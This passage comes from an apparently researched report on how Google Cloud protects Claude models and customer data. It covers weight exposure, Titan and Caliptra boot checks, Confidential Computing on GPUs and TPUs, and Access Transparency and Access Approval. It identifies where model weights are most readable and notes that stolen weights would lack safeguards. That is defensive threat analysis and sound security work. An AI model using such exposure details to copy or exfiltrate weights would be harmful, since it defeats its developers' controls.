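The limit is a good way to reduce misuse by people who send prompts, but it may do almost nothing to keep the weights of Mythos 5 in fewer places. Anthropic says Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with additional safeguards, particularly for cybersecurity and biology. If those safeguards are separate programs that check prompts and replies, the two models could have identical weights. Google would then hold the Mythos 5 weights wherever it runs Fable 5, which is generally available, and anyone who stole them would get the model without the safeguards.

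Anthropic may instead have trained some of the safeguards into Fable 5, in which case its weights would differ somewhat from Mythos 5's. A thief could still try to remove the safeguards with further training. Either way, the number of customers who may call Mythos 5 is a poor guide to how exposed its weights are.

### What a caller can take away

None of the permissions described here lets a customer download Claude's weights. The model policy includes a `deploy` action, but Google reserves it for models without a managed API, such as open models that customers run on rented machines. The relevant action for Claude is `predict`, so even an administrator with every role in a project cannot download the weights. A thief who takes over the administrator's account could not download them either, but could run up a large bill, read stored prompts and turn off the customer's log.

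The customer's own controls don't protect Anthropic from a dishonest customer, who can allow every model and keep no optional logs. Anthropic then depends on the measures the customer can't switch off: the reseller ban, Google's quotas, the approval process for Mythos and the compulsory logs.

Those logs may help most against distillation, which means training another model to imitate Claude from its replies. Anthropic's terms refer to a "prohibition on training" in its customer agreements, and Google may use the logs to check whether customers are breaking contractual restrictions on use. Thousands of requests covering every kind of task could look suspicious even if each one is harmless. But a customer could spread them over many accounts, or use Sonnet and Opus, for which Google describes no such log.

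## How Titan and Titanium protect Google's servers

A thief who can't get Claude's weights through the API has to break into the machines that hold them. Google's defences on those machines begin in the hardware. Titan is a security chip that checks a machine's firmware before the machine starts and gives the machine an identity. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* describes Titan as one of six components of the wider Titanium design. Google last updated that document in September 2024, so parts may be out of date.

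When an ordinary server starts, its processor first runs firmware, stored on a flash chip, that sets up the hardware and loads the operating system. An attacker who can rewrite the flash chip controls everything that loads afterwards, including any security software. Reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove the malicious code, because it is stored on the flash chip. The attacker could rewrite the chip at the factory, during delivery or while repairing the server.

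### What Titan checks when a server starts

Titan sits between the flash chip and the processor that reads it, on a connection called the SPI bus. That processor may be a server's CPU, an AI accelerator or the baseboard management controller, a small computer through which administrators control the server remotely. Google Cloud's *Titan hardware chip*, last updated in January 2025, describes what happens when the power comes on:

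1. Titan holds the processor in reset, so it can't run any code. Titan's own small processor starts from code that the factory built permanently into the chip.
2. Titan tests its memory for signs of tampering.
3. The permanent code checks the signature on Titan's firmware and then loads that firmware.
4. Titan's firmware checks the signature on the server's boot firmware. The server's processor can't read the flash chip until this check succeeds.
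5. Titan releases the processor, which runs the boot firmware.
6. The boot firmware loads the rest of the software, up to the operating system, and can send Titan a fingerprint of each part.

The signature checks use public-key cryptography. Google signs each approved version of the firmware with a private key, and Titan uses the matching public key to confirm that Google signed that exact file. If an attacker changes a single bit, the check fails. Google keeps the private key for Titan's own firmware in an offline hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, and no employee can use the key alone.

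The fingerprints in the last step are hashes, short values that change whenever the file changes. A signature check determines whether code may run, and the hashes give Google's other systems a record of what ran that they can examine later. Google can therefore identify the software on a machine from the first instruction onward, as well as the microcode patches (small corrections to the processor's built-in logic) that the machine loaded before that.

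Titan protects much less against attacks on software that is already running. If someone exploits a flaw in the operating system an hour after startup, the stored firmware still has a valid signature. Restarting the machine should remove the attacker, and if they also changed the stored code, the checks should catch the change. Titan is therefore good at stopping attackers from staying on a machine permanently, but a thief who only wants to copy a file may not need to stay long. Cutress (2018) reported in *Hot Chips 2018* that when someone at the chip conference asked Google's speaker where the next vulnerability was, the speaker answered that software is the weakest link.

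### How a machine gets an identity and credentials

Each Titan chip gets its identity in a secure room at the factory, where machines do all the work and four cameras monitor the room. A Titan chip called a Scribe, encased in epoxy with tamper-evident markings, starts each new chip and feeds it the setup firmware. The new chip generates a random secret and burns it into its own fuses without revealing it, even to the Scribe. The chip then derives a public key from the secret, and the Scribe signs a record containing that key and sends the record to a Google database.

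When a new server joins Google's network, Google can confirm that its Titan chip is genuine by looking up the chip's public key in the database. A thief who stole a Scribe couldn't use it to register fake chips, because the Scribe holds its signing key only in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off.

Titan also mixes the identity of its firmware into the keys it derives from the secret. In simplified form:

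```
key = f(device secret, hash of firmware)
```

Here f is a one-way function, so nobody can work out the secret from the key. If someone changes the firmware, its hash changes and the chip derives a different key. The chip then can't authenticate as the same chip with approved firmware, even though its secret hasn't changed.

Google uses these keys to protect machine credentials, which its servers use to identify themselves to each other before exchanging data. An internal certificate authority coordinates them. According to Google Cloud's guide to boot integrity, Google seals a machine's credentials to a boot policy, which specifies the firmware and software versions it allows. Sealing encrypts the credentials so that only that machine can unlock them, and only after it has started with allowed versions. An attacker who takes over a running server can probably use its credentials there,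 but can't unlock a copy of the sealed credentials on another machine.

Titan can also make tampering with logs detectable. It attaches the next value of a counter to each entry and signs the two together. The counter can only go up, so if someone deletes entry 57, the jump from 56 to 58 remains visible. According to *Titan in depth* (Savagaonkar and Porter, 2017), this works even against insiders with root access (full administrative control of the machine). The log doesn't stop such an insider from reading data, but they can't change or delete its entries undetected.

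### Revoking old code

Titan checks the firmware's signature each time the server starts, and checks the signature on every update before it reaches the server's flash chip. An attacker could try to reinstall an old version with a known flaw, which may still have a valid signature from Google. Google therefore revokes versions it no longer allows, and Titan rejects attempts to install them.

Titan's own firmware could also have a flaw that makes its checks unreliable. Google gives each version a security version number and raises it when a new version fixes a vulnerability. The chip's hardware attests to the number, so flawed firmware can't report a higher one. Savagaonkar and Porter write that Google can also issue new certificates that only patched chips can use, so it doesn't have to replace every chip in its data centres.

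The consequences of a failed check depend on what failed. Titan has two banks of flash for its own firmware, so Google can update one while the chip runs from the other. If both banks fail, the hardware is dead, according to Cutress. If the server's boot firmware has a bad signature, Titan keeps the processor in reset and the server doesn't start. If a server starts with software that doesn't match the policy, Google's control plane (the systems that manage its machines) gives it no work and flags it for investigation or repair.

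A server that fails the check is also of little use to an attacker, because it can't unlock the credentials it needs to talk to other machines. Google's latest motherboards can restore all of a server's firmware from one working Titan chip, so Google doesn't have to throw a machine away just because it failed the check.

### Caliptra, offload processors and motherboards

Because Titan sits outside the processor, an attacker with physical access could attach a device to the SPI bus that lets Titan check the genuine firmware and then feeds the processor something else. Caliptra addresses this by putting a root of trust inside the chip package, where there is no exposed connection to tamper with. It is an open-source design for chips such as CPUs, GPUs and TPUs, and Google contributes to it. The Caliptra circuit measures the chip's firmware and settings and signs the result with a key that the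 hardware protects.

Caliptra also records whether a chip's debugging functions are on. Engineers need these functions to investigate faults, but Google Cloud writes that they give "the highest conceivable level of data access in server systems". Google gives no production work to a server with the wrong debug settings. This helps protect weights on an accelerator, but only if the accelerator has Caliptra. Google doesn't list which of its chips do, and Caliptra is a circuit that can't be added to an existing chip. Google Cloud's *Remote attestation of disaggregated machines* says that Google designed its checks to work with open industry standards for communication between all these parts.

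Titanium offload processors take over storage and network traffic from the server's main processor and encrypt the data as it passes through them, so fewer components handle unencrypted data or its keys. The offload processors also filter the commands that customers' programs send to third-party drives, which may have flaws.

Google's custom motherboards protect mostly against physical tampering. Google leaves out debug ports and other unneeded connectors, makes the serial console (a basic maintenance connection) read-only, and has the board signal when someone plugs in or removes something. The system that controls memory access also limits which parts of memory a plugged-in device can read. Some machines use another company's board design, and in those an offload processor relays the management traffic so that Google doesn't have to rely on the other company's security.

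### Confidential Computing

Titan and Caliptra establish that a server runs approved software, but approved software normally lets an administrator read the server's memory. Confidential Computing restricts this access. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that only the processor holds, and blocks the hypervisor from reading the contents. AMD's version is SEV and Intel's is TDX. The processor decrypts data internally when computing with it, so programs inside the virtual machine work normally, while an administrator outside it sees only encrypted memory.

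The owner of the data also needs to know that the environment is real, since an administrator could falsely claim that the protection is on. In the process described in Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*, the virtual machine and its host measure the hardware and software state during startup, and a separate verifier evaluates the evidence. The owner then releases an encryption key only if the result is acceptable. Google can be the verifier, but *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) reports that since June 2026 customers can use Intel instead for some workloads. It also describes new open-source tools that let a program check a server in this way before sending it a prompt, so that nothing between the two can read the text.

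Confidential Computing sometimes has flaws of its own. In its release notes, Google Cloud reported a vulnerability in AMD's Turin processors in October 2025, vulnerabilities in Intel TDX firmware in February and August 2026, and one in AMD's most advanced version of SEV in April 2026. Google patches the flaws, and the number isn't surprising given that researchers attack these technologies constantly. But a model's owner would have to accept that for some days or weeks in a typical year, the isolation may be weaker than the attestation indicates.

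### Keys that no single employee can fetch

Servers get keys and credentials from Google's back-end services, which would be an attractive target for an insider. Google says that operators cannot log in to these systems to retrieve keys, and that no one person can take the more dangerous administrative actions alone. It keeps the most important root keys either offline, in hardware security modules and safes, or in the memory of several machines that must agree before they act. It also runs the services that issue keys inside Confidential Computing, so root access to one of their machines isn't enough to get the keys.

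The services are regional, so an attacker who breaks into machines in Belgium should need further credentials, from separate systems, to reach machines in Iowa. In 2024, Google was still adding regional information to its internal access systems, and it hasn't published its progress. This separation would protect weights less than most data, because a thief needs only one copy of them.

### Google's list of threats

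Google's document is organised around three attackers: an insider with physical access to the hardware, an insider who can log in, and an outsider who attacks over the network. It doesn't include Google itself as a possible attacker, so that case needs separate treatment. The defences in this table come from the document, but the last column is inference.

| Threat | Google's main defence | What remains possible |
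|---|---|---|
| An insider steals a drive | Encryption, with keys that never stay permanently on the storage machine | Asking the storage service for the data |
| An insider taps a network cable | Network cards that encrypt traffic | Attacking the machine at either end |
| Someone implants firmware | Titan and Caliptra reject it, and the control plane excludes the machine | Exploiting a flaw in firmware that Google approved |
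| An attacker reinstalls old, flawed firmware | Revocation through Titan | Using a flaw that Google doesn't know about |
| An insider plugs in a malicious device | Fewer connectors, and limits on what a device can read | A more sophisticated device on an internal connection |
| An insider freezes and removes memory (a cold-boot attack) | Memory encryption through Confidential Computing | The same attack on a server without memory encryption |
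| An insider misuses login credentials | Offload processors, and data access only through defined interfaces | Misusing an interface that the insider's job requires |

The cold-boot attack works because memory chips keep their contents for a short time after losing power, and longer when very cold. An insider could chill a memory module, carry it out and read it elsewhere. Google also encrypts the memory of some machines that don't use Confidential Computing, but mentions this only for "lower assurance edge data centers". An ordinary server in one of its main data centres may therefore depend on guards, cameras and metal detectors to prevent this attack. Google says the detectors accurately catch people carrying out storage media, but doesn't mention memory modules.

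Google says its staff can't use their credentials to reach the layer beneath the virtual machines that customers rent, and that they can reach customer data only through defined interfaces. This is a strong commitment against misused credentials, but Google makes it about rented virtual machines. It may have equally strict rules for the staff who run Google-managed Claude, though this document doesn't show them.

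Several other threats on the list come from customers who rent a virtual machine and use it to spy on other customers on the same physical machine, for example by measuring small timing differences to guess what another program is doing. These attacks matter much less for Claude, because a customer who only calls Claude can't run programs on the machine that serves it. They could still matter if Claude shared its machines with rented virtual machines, which seems unlikely for such large models.

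### Following a file from disk to accelerator

Suppose a server has to load a model's weights, assumed earlier to be a one-terabyte file, from Google's encrypted drives into its accelerators. Google hasn't published how it does this for Claude, so the example combines Google's general documentation with how such systems normally work.

The file is encrypted on the drives, so a thief who takes them can't read it without the keys. The storage server requests the keys from a key management service, and Caliptra lets Google require the right hardware identity and unaltered firmware before the service releases them. Encryption on disk doesn't restrict programs or engineers with permission to read the file through the storage service, because they receive it decrypted. For disks that customers rent, Google also sells a confidential mode in which only an isolated hardware environment handles the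 sensitive keys.

When the file then crosses the network, the sending machine's network card encrypts it using PSP, a method Google has published, and the receiving machine's card decrypts it. Someone who taps the cable or controls a switch sees only encrypted traffic. The file is probably safest at this stage, at least on Google's general network.

An ordinary server holds the file unencrypted in memory. Anyone with root access can read it there, as can an attacker who exploits a flaw in the operating system or the hypervisor. Titan's check that the server is running the operating system Google approved doesn't prevent this, because the approved system lets root read memory. With Confidential Computing, only the software inside the protected environment could read the file.

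The server then copies the file to its accelerators over an internal connection. A device on that connection could record the data, although Google's motherboards make it hard to attach one. In 2024 Google was starting to encrypt this type of connection as the industry's technology matured. According to Lugani and Narjala, data stays encrypted between the CPU and GPU on Google's newer confidential GPU machines.

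A one-terabyte file doesn't fit on one accelerator. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the file would need at least 13 of them, each holding a slice. The memory is in the same package as the chip, so an insider can't pull it out like an ordinary memory module. But the server that controls the accelerators can usually copy their memory, so a root user could probably collect the slices and reassemble the file. One of Google's stated design principles is that data inside a chip package is encrypted with keys that stay in the package, but Google doesn't say which accelerators work this way.

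The accelerators also exchange data with each other. Most of it is intermediate results, but some systems also send slices of the weights between accelerators when they load a model. Google's only statement about protecting this traffic is that some of its machine-learning infrastructure uses "proprietary transport security mechanisms". These may be as good as PSP or better. In the same document, Google endorses the principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public, but outsiders can't test these mechanisms without knowing how they work.

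The weights are most exposed in server memory on a machine without Confidential Computing. The whole file is there in readable form, and an insider could copy it with ordinary administrative tools. The weights are almost as exposed on the accelerators. Copying them from there takes more work, but they stay there for as long as the model runs, while the copy in server memory may last only a few minutes.

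Converge Digest reports that data can stream from storage straight into the memory of Google's newest TPUs, the eighth generation, bypassing the host's CPU. Google built this for speed, but skipping the server's memory would also remove one readable copy of the weights. An administrator who controls the accelerators would still be a threat.

If both the server and the accelerators used Confidential Computing, an attacker would probably request the file from the storage service instead. The owner could prevent that by holding the decryption key and releasing it only after attestation. The main remaining risk would then be the software inside the protected environment.

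### Confidential Computing on GPUs and TPUs in late 2026

Confidential Computing protects only the workloads that use it, and customers can turn it on for a virtual machine only when creating the machine. It has been available for ordinary processors since 2020, but support for accelerators came much later, and most of Google's options for them are limited or not for sale.

| Hardware | Status in late 2026 | Main limit |
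|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | Generally available since July 2025 | One GPU per machine, no clusters |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | Generally available since August 2026 | One GPU per machine, no clusters |
| TPUs that customers rent | Not available | TPU 8tx announced, no release date |
| TPUs in Google's Private AI Compute | In use | Google's own service |
| Nvidia GPUs in Apple's Private Cloud Compute | In use, in preview from summer 2026 | Built for Apple |

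The confidential GPU machines Google sells are too small for the largest models. According to Google Cloud's *Supported configurations*, a customer can't join them into a cluster. The RTX PRO 6000 has 96 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than the H100, so the one-terabyte file is more than ten times the size of either GPU's memory. A company could run a small or medium-sized model this way. If Claude's largest models are anywhere near a terabyte, Google couldn't run them on these machines.

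According to the same page, customers can't attach TPUs to confidential virtual machines. This could matter a good deal for Claude if the Google-managed service runs on TPUs, which neither Google nor Anthropic has confirmed.

Google plans to close the gap with TPU 8tx, which uses the same TPU silicon as Google's training system, TPU 8t, but has an AMD host processor instead of Google's own. Vahdat (2026) announced it on 9 November in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, and Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed it as "coming soon" a few days later. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that Google has given no specifications, prices or shipping dates.

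The host processor makes the system confidential, according to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*. AMD's SEV extends the protected environment from the host to the accelerators, and checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. Data stays encrypted in the host's memory and in transit. AMD describes the protection while the TPU is computing as hardware isolation, which may mean the TPU's own memory isn't encrypted. The host is a Turin processor, from the family with the October 2025 vulnerability, though Google will presumably have fixed that well before customers get the system.

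Unlike in most of the announcements discussed so far, Google says here that the hardware protects model weights. It has a practical reason to mention them, because it will let selected customers install TPU 8tx in their own data centres, where non-Google staff can physically access the machines. TechRadar also mentions a link to Google's 2027 qualification schedule, so probably no Claude customer depends on TPU 8tx yet.

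Google can build protections beyond those in the products it sells. Private AI Compute, its service for processing users' private data with Gemini in the cloud, already isolates TPUs from their hosts. InfoQ (2025) reported that Google had extended Titanium to TPU hardware for this service, and Google says this began with Trillium, its sixth-generation TPU. Google describes the result as "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, the protected environment of Confidential Computing), which suggests that the technology is different but that Google considers it about as good. Trillium and its successor, Ironwood, are both in general use, so Google could in principle protect Claude on TPUs in the same way, but it has published nothing to suggest that it does.

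*Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) describes how Apple has run some of its AI features on Google's servers since June 2026, using Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Intel TDX and Titan together. Google's public list doesn't include that combination and pairs Intel TDX only with the older H100. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple keeps complete control of the software, and its devices won't send data to any software Apple hasn't approved.

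Apple also decided not to rely on Confidential Computing alone. It keeps an append-only record of every piece of Google hardware in the system. For the most sensitive components, it requires proof from two roots of trust made by independent companies, so a flaw in Titan or Intel's processor alone would not be enough to fool Apple. Apple did this to protect its users' data, but a model owner with enough bargaining power could ask for similar protection for its weights. Neither Google nor Anthropic has publicly described such an arrangement for Claude.

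## How Access Transparency and Access Approval govern Google staff

Some Google staff need access to customers' projects to fix faults and investigate abuse, and Google's hardware checks can't stop an engineer whose job includes reading the data. Google gives customers two controls over this access. Access Transparency logs it for the customer to see, and Access Approval requires staff to ask the customer first.

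### What Access Transparency records

Access Transparency logs record what Google's staff do, while Cloud Audit Logs record what members of the customer's own organisation do, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Transparency*. If a Google support engineer reads a bank's stored prompt, the entry belongs in the Access Transparency log, whereas the same action by the bank's own developer belongs in the audit log.

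In September 2025, customers still had to turn Access Transparency on, which required the Access Transparency Admin role for the whole organisation. It is now on by default for every organisation, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding and using Access Transparency logs*, and Google Cloud's *Enabling Access Transparency* now explains only how to check that it is on. The project has to belong to an organisation, so a lone developer who calls Claude from a personal project probably has no such log. A customer's employee needs the Private Logs Viewer role to read the entries, and many customers presumably have the log but have never opened it.

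Google's guide includes a sample entry. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `principalJobTitle` | Engineering | The person's type of job |
| `principalEmployingEntity` | Google LLC | The company that employs the person |
| `principalOfficeCountry` | US | Where the person has a permanent desk |
| `principalPhysicalLocationCountry` | CA | Where the person was at the time |
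| `product` | Cloud Storage | The service that held the data |
| `reason` | CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT, with a case number | Why the person needed access |
| `permissionType` | DATA_READ and ADMIN_READ | What the person had permission to do |
| `methodName` | GoogleInternal.Read | What the person did |
| `resourceName` | One file in a storage bucket | What the person accessed |
| `accessApprovals` | The number of an approval request | The customer's permission, if it uses Access Approval |

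In the sample entry, an engineer based in the United States read a file while in Canada to work on a support case. The entry doesn't name the engineer, so a customer suspicious of the access would have to ask Google who it was. For staff in countries with small populations, Google lists only the continent, presumably because the country could be enough to identify someone.

In the permission field, DATA_READ means that the person had permission to read Customer Data. Google warns that it doesn't confirm that they read any, so an entry can make the access look more serious than it was.

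If the job title is "Support Agent", an AI support agent rather than a person accessed the data, and both location fields contain only question marks.

The two timestamps in the sample entry show that it reached the logging system about 13 seconds after it was written. Google (2025) describes the logs for Workspace, its office software, as "real time", but its guide for cloud customers gives no maximum delay. A customer can set an alert for when accesses pass a certain number, but someone could read a prompt in even 13 seconds.

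### The reasons staff can give

Every entry includes one of five reason codes. The examples in this table are invented:

| Reason code | When Google uses it | Example for a Claude customer |
|---|---|---|
| CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT | The customer asked for help | A company reports gaps in its log of Claude prompts |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE | Google is investigating or repairing a fault on its own initiative | An engineer repairs corrupted data in that log |
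| GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT | Google is responding to an alert or outage | An engineer checks whether an outage affected the company |
| GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW | Google is checking security, fraud, abuse or compliance | A reviewer reads a prompt that a safety system flagged |
| THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST | Google is responding to a legal request | Prosecutors obtain an order for stored prompts |

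The customer can check the first reason, because it knows whether it opened that support case. The second is much harder to check, since Google doesn't share the ticket numbers of its internal investigations. A dishonest employee would therefore do better to give a reason the customer can't check, though Google could still compare it with its own tickets.

### Access that leaves no entry

Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* states that Google logs when its staff access "content that you've uploaded" to a supported service, and lists five exceptions. Customers who call Claude do not upload its weights.

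The first covers cases where the law forbids Google to tell the customer. If a government asks for Customer Data, Google's policy is to direct that government to the customer. But if a court orders Google to hand over a company's prompts and keep the order secret, the company gets no log entry, so an empty log is poor evidence that no government has read the prompts.

The second exception covers Google staff who were given access through the customer's own IAM policy. Suppose a retailer adds a Google consultant to its project to help set up Claude. The consultant's activity falls under Cloud Audit Logs, as a retailer employee's would. Some of those logs, including the ones for model use, are off by default, so the consultant may be able to read data without leaving a record in Cloud Audit Logs or Access Transparency.

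Google also creates no entry when the access doesn't target Customer Data. Google gives the example of an employee who looks up the average size of records in a database that contains many customers' content. The exception would probably also cover an engineer who measured the average length of prompts to Claude across all customers. This seems fairly harmless if the average includes enough customers.

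The fourth exception covers public identifiers and resource names, including project IDs and the names of storage buckets, virtual machines and database tables. A project called `acme-takeover-2027` could reveal a company's plans to Google staff, and Access Transparency wouldn't show who saw the name.

The last exception, for Google's standard automated systems, covers by far the most activity. Google's software handles every prompt to Google-managed Claude, so without this exception a busy customer could get millions of log entries a day. Google checks that each automated job comes from production code that several parties have reviewed for security and privacy. An employee who writes a script to read the data therefore shouldn't be able to avoid the log unless colleagues approve the script. The exception presumably covers the programs that scan prompts for abuse and the automatic transfer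 of Fable 5 prompts to Anthropic.

Vertex AI has further exceptions. In Google Cloud's *Supported services* list for Access Transparency, a note warns that staff access to data on the platform "isn't always logged". Google Cloud gives the details on a separate page. Google may not log access when a customer:

- serves predictions from a model it trained itself, using a custom container (a package of the customer's own software);
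- uses Vertex Explainable AI, a tool for explaining predictions, with a custom container;
- uses datasets or models for AutoML forecasting, which predicts future values such as sales;
- uses certain other components that Google lists.

The first three don't apply to an ordinary call to Claude, because the customer neither trains the model nor supplies a container. They could apply to a larger system that includes Claude. For example, an insurer might sort letters with a model it trained itself and then have Claude summarise them. Google's staff could look at the letters during sorting without creating a log entry, even if Access Transparency fully covers the summarising.

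Access Transparency also has an exception for BigQuery, where Google writes the log of Claude prompts for customers that keep one. Support staff can view the text of database queries without necessarily creating an Access Transparency entry, although viewing the results does create one. If a hospital searches its stored prompts for a patient's name, the query text contains that name.

### How Access Approval works

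Access Approval requires Access Transparency. The customer has to turn on Access Approval for a project, a folder or the whole organisation. By default, it then applies to every service that supports it, including services Google adds later, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*.

Suppose an insurer has turned it on and opens a support case because some Claude prompts are missing from its log:

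1. A Google engineer requests access to the log, giving the support case as the reason.
2. Access Approval notifies the insurer by email or through Pub/Sub, Google's service for sending messages between programs.
3. An employee of the insurer with the Access Approval Approver role looks at the request. The engineer still can't read the log.
4. The approver chooses when the access should end and approves the request. They could also dismiss it or ignore it.
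5. The engineer reads the log, and Access Transparency records this.
6. The access ends at the chosen time. It ends earlier if the insurer revokes it or Google closes the support case.

A Google employee doesn't get access if the customer dismisses the request or ignores it. Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests* says that Google automatically dismisses a request after 14 days, or when it expires if that is sooner. Google prefers customers to dismiss requests they don't want, because this prompts the employee to follow up.

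Any Google employee who matches an approval's terms, such as the reason and the location, can use it until it ends, not only the engineer who asked. The sample request in Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* is for five days of access to an entire project, and approval for a project includes everything in it. The insurer may therefore prefer to reject a request for the project and wait for one that names only the log. However, approval doesn't give anyone new permissions at Google, so an employee whose job doesn't allow access to the log still can't read it.

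The location terms can specify the country where the employee has a desk and the country they are in at the time of access. An AI support agent has neither, so it is unclear how these terms would apply to one.

Google Cloud warns that Access Approval may make support take much longer, and that its service guarantees don't cover disruption caused by the customer's use of Access Approval. It advises against turning the control on for projects that need high availability and fast support. A company whose customer service runs on Claude probably has such a project. If it still wanted Access Approval, it could have someone on call at night to answer requests, or set a policy that automatically approves some of them, such as those linked to its own support cases.

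### When staff don't have to wait

All five general exceptions to Access Transparency also apply to Access Approval. For example, Google doesn't ask customers to approve access by the automated systems that process their prompts.

Google can also approve an access request itself when staff need urgent access to investigate an outage or respond to a legal request. Access Approval records the request as "auto-approved", and Access Transparency logs the access as usual. Google used to leave these cases out of the approval history. It now includes them, but the customer still finds out too late to refuse.

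Auto-approval is off for customers who use either of two stricter packages, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. A customer can also require approvals to be signed with its own key, which it can keep outside Google Cloud. Google recommends combining this with Key Access Justifications, which shows the customer why Google wants to use an encryption key and lets the customer refuse. The combination gives the customer much more control over stored data, but only if the data is encrypted with a key the customer controls, and Google's abuse-monitoring logs are not encrypted that way.

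### Whether the controls cover calls to Claude

Access Transparency probably covers calls to Claude, because Google lists "Generative AI on Vertex AI" among the supported services and Claude is a generative model on Vertex AI. But Google warns that some of the platform's security controls don't work with its generative AI features.

The best place to check whether Access Transparency covers Claude is Google Cloud's table of security controls, which has a row for online prediction with partner models and a column for Access Transparency. Online prediction means answering a request immediately, as in an ordinary call to Claude. A customer should check that cell before relying on the log, because Google's other pages give only indirect evidence of coverage. One row covers all partner models, so the table doesn't distinguish Claude from Grok or Mistral's models. The table has separate rows for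 batch jobs and stored context with many Gemini models, but not with partner models. Even a tick for online prediction would therefore leave some doubt about whether batches of Claude requests are covered.

For Sonnet, Opus and Haiku in ordinary use, there may be little for Google's staff to read, because Google doesn't log prompts by default. Access Transparency would then matter mainly for staff who can see prompts while the service is processing them. Google has, or has had, tools for looking at customers' content in its machine-learning services. One of its examples of a logged action is an "AI Platform debugging console lookup on customer content", which refers to the predecessor of Vertex AI.

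It is less certain that Access Approval covers Claude. In July 2025, Google Cloud offered Access Approval for Vertex AI only to customers who asked for it. It is now generally available for the platform, according to Google Cloud's *Supported services* list for Access Approval. The Chinese edition of the list, Google Cloud's *支援的服務*, gives eight supported functions:

- online prediction;
- batch prediction;
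- the Model Registry, where customers keep track of their models;
- training;
- Pipelines, which automate the steps of building a model;
- model monitoring;
- Vector Search, which finds similar items in a large collection;
- model tuning.

The table of security controls also uses "online prediction" as the name of the partner models' row, which suggests that Access Approval covers Claude. But the list doesn't mention partner models or generative AI. Most of the other functions on it are for customers who build or adapt their own models, and Google has long used "online prediction" for calls to those models too. A company that needs the right to refuse access to its Claude prompts should ask Google to confirm in writing that it has that right.

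### A reviewer reads a flagged prompt

Suppose a German manufacturer uses Claude Fable 5.2 through the EU endpoint. One of its engineers wants to fix a flaw in the control software for a water pump, so they paste in the code and ask how an attacker could take it over. A safety system flags the prompt. Google already has a copy in the compulsory 30-day log for Fable models, and an authorised Google employee in the United States opens that copy.

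The manufacturer should then get an entry in its Access Transparency log. This one follows the format of Google's sample, with invented values and some fields left out:

```
{
 jsonPayload: {
  location: {
   principalOfficeCountry: "US"
   principalEmployingEntity: "Google LLC"
   principalPhysicalLocationCountry: "US"
  }
  principalJobTitle: "Engineering"
  product: [ "Vertex AI" ]
  reason: [
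   { type: "GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW" }
  ]
  permissionDetails: [
   { permissionType: "DATA_READ", logAccessed: true }
  ]
  accesses: [
   { methodName: "GoogleInternal.Read"
     resourceName: "//aiplatform.googleapis.com/projects/PUMP_PROJECT" }
  ]
 }
 timestamp: "2026-12-03T14:20:05Z"
 receiveTimestamp: "2026-12-03T14:20:18Z"
}
```

When Google staff read the compulsory abuse monitoring log, Access Transparency probably records an entry. Google Cloud says in its abuse monitoring guide that the log adheres to Access Transparency. The contract for these models treats both prompts and replies as Customer Data, and the reason code covers checks on whether a customer is following Google's terms. None of the five general exceptions seems to apply.

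The manufacturer would learn that someone at Google had read data from this project as part of a review. It might not learn which prompt they read, because the resource name could be as general as the one in this example. It also wouldn't learn what the reviewer decided unless Google asked it for an explanation or suspended its access.

The field `logAccessed` could make an access look less serious to the manufacturer than it is. The abuse log in this case contains the whole prompt, including the pump's software, but Google uses the field for access to logging data "without access to the data directly", which sounds as if the reviewer saw only technical records. Google might not set the field for abuse logs, however.

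The manufacturer chose the EU endpoint, so it may also be surprised if the reviewer is outside the EU. Storing the log in the EU doesn't necessarily stop an employee elsewhere from reading it. Customers who need to restrict where Google staff work can use Assured Workloads, a stricter set of controls that Google applies before considering any approval.

### Whether Google would ask first

Even if the manufacturer had turned on Access Approval, Google probably wouldn't ask before opening the prompt. The Google Cloud addendum for these models lets authorised staff review prompts regardless of the customer's "previous elections or permissions", and turning on Access Approval could well count as one of these. Google's guide lists Access Transparency, but not Access Approval, among the assurances that apply to the log. Asking would also give a customer who was planning an attack the chance to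 refuse.

Google has the stronger argument that it doesn't need approval for abuse reviews, because the addendum overrides the rest of the contract where they conflict. But a customer who read only the pages on Access Approval could reasonably expect Google to ask for approval. Google's list of exceptions doesn't mention abuse reviews, and it says auto-approval is for outages and legal requests. A review is also one of the reasons Google can give in an approval request.

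If the engineer had sent the same prompt to Sonnet 5.5 in ordinary use, Google would have had no compulsory log to review. If Google shares Fable 5.2 prompts with Anthropic, as it does for Fable 5, someone at Anthropic might read the prompt too. Because that person doesn't work for Google, the manufacturer probably wouldn't see an entry in its Access Transparency log.

### Revealing access and preventing it

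Access Transparency can only show that someone had access. If the reviewer copied the pump's software and sold it, the manufacturer could use the log entry to complain, ask Google who the reviewer was and perhaps go to court, but it couldn't make the software secret again. The log may still prevent some thefts, because an employee who knows the customer will see an entry has a good reason not to look without permission.

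Access Approval can prevent access, but only where Google has to ask for approval. It also depends on the approver's judgment, and an approver who gets ten requests a week and has never found a problem will probably stop reading them carefully.

Both controls depend on Google's own systems working properly and reporting accurately. Those systems determine whether a person or an approved program is reading the data, write the log entry, and hold back access until the customer approves. The customer sees only the result, so if there is no entry, they can't tell whether nobody read the data, an exception applied, or the system failed to record the access.

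If the customer holds the key used to sign approvals, Google can't easily forge one. But the signature doesn't prove that nobody read the data without requesting approval.

A single dishonest employee would have to get past systems that other people at Google built and run, which should be difficult. But Google as a company could change those systems. An encryption key that the customer keeps outside Google Cloud is harder to bypass, because Google needs the key to decrypt the stored data, regardless of what its logs record.

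## Whether Google's promises cover a partner's weights

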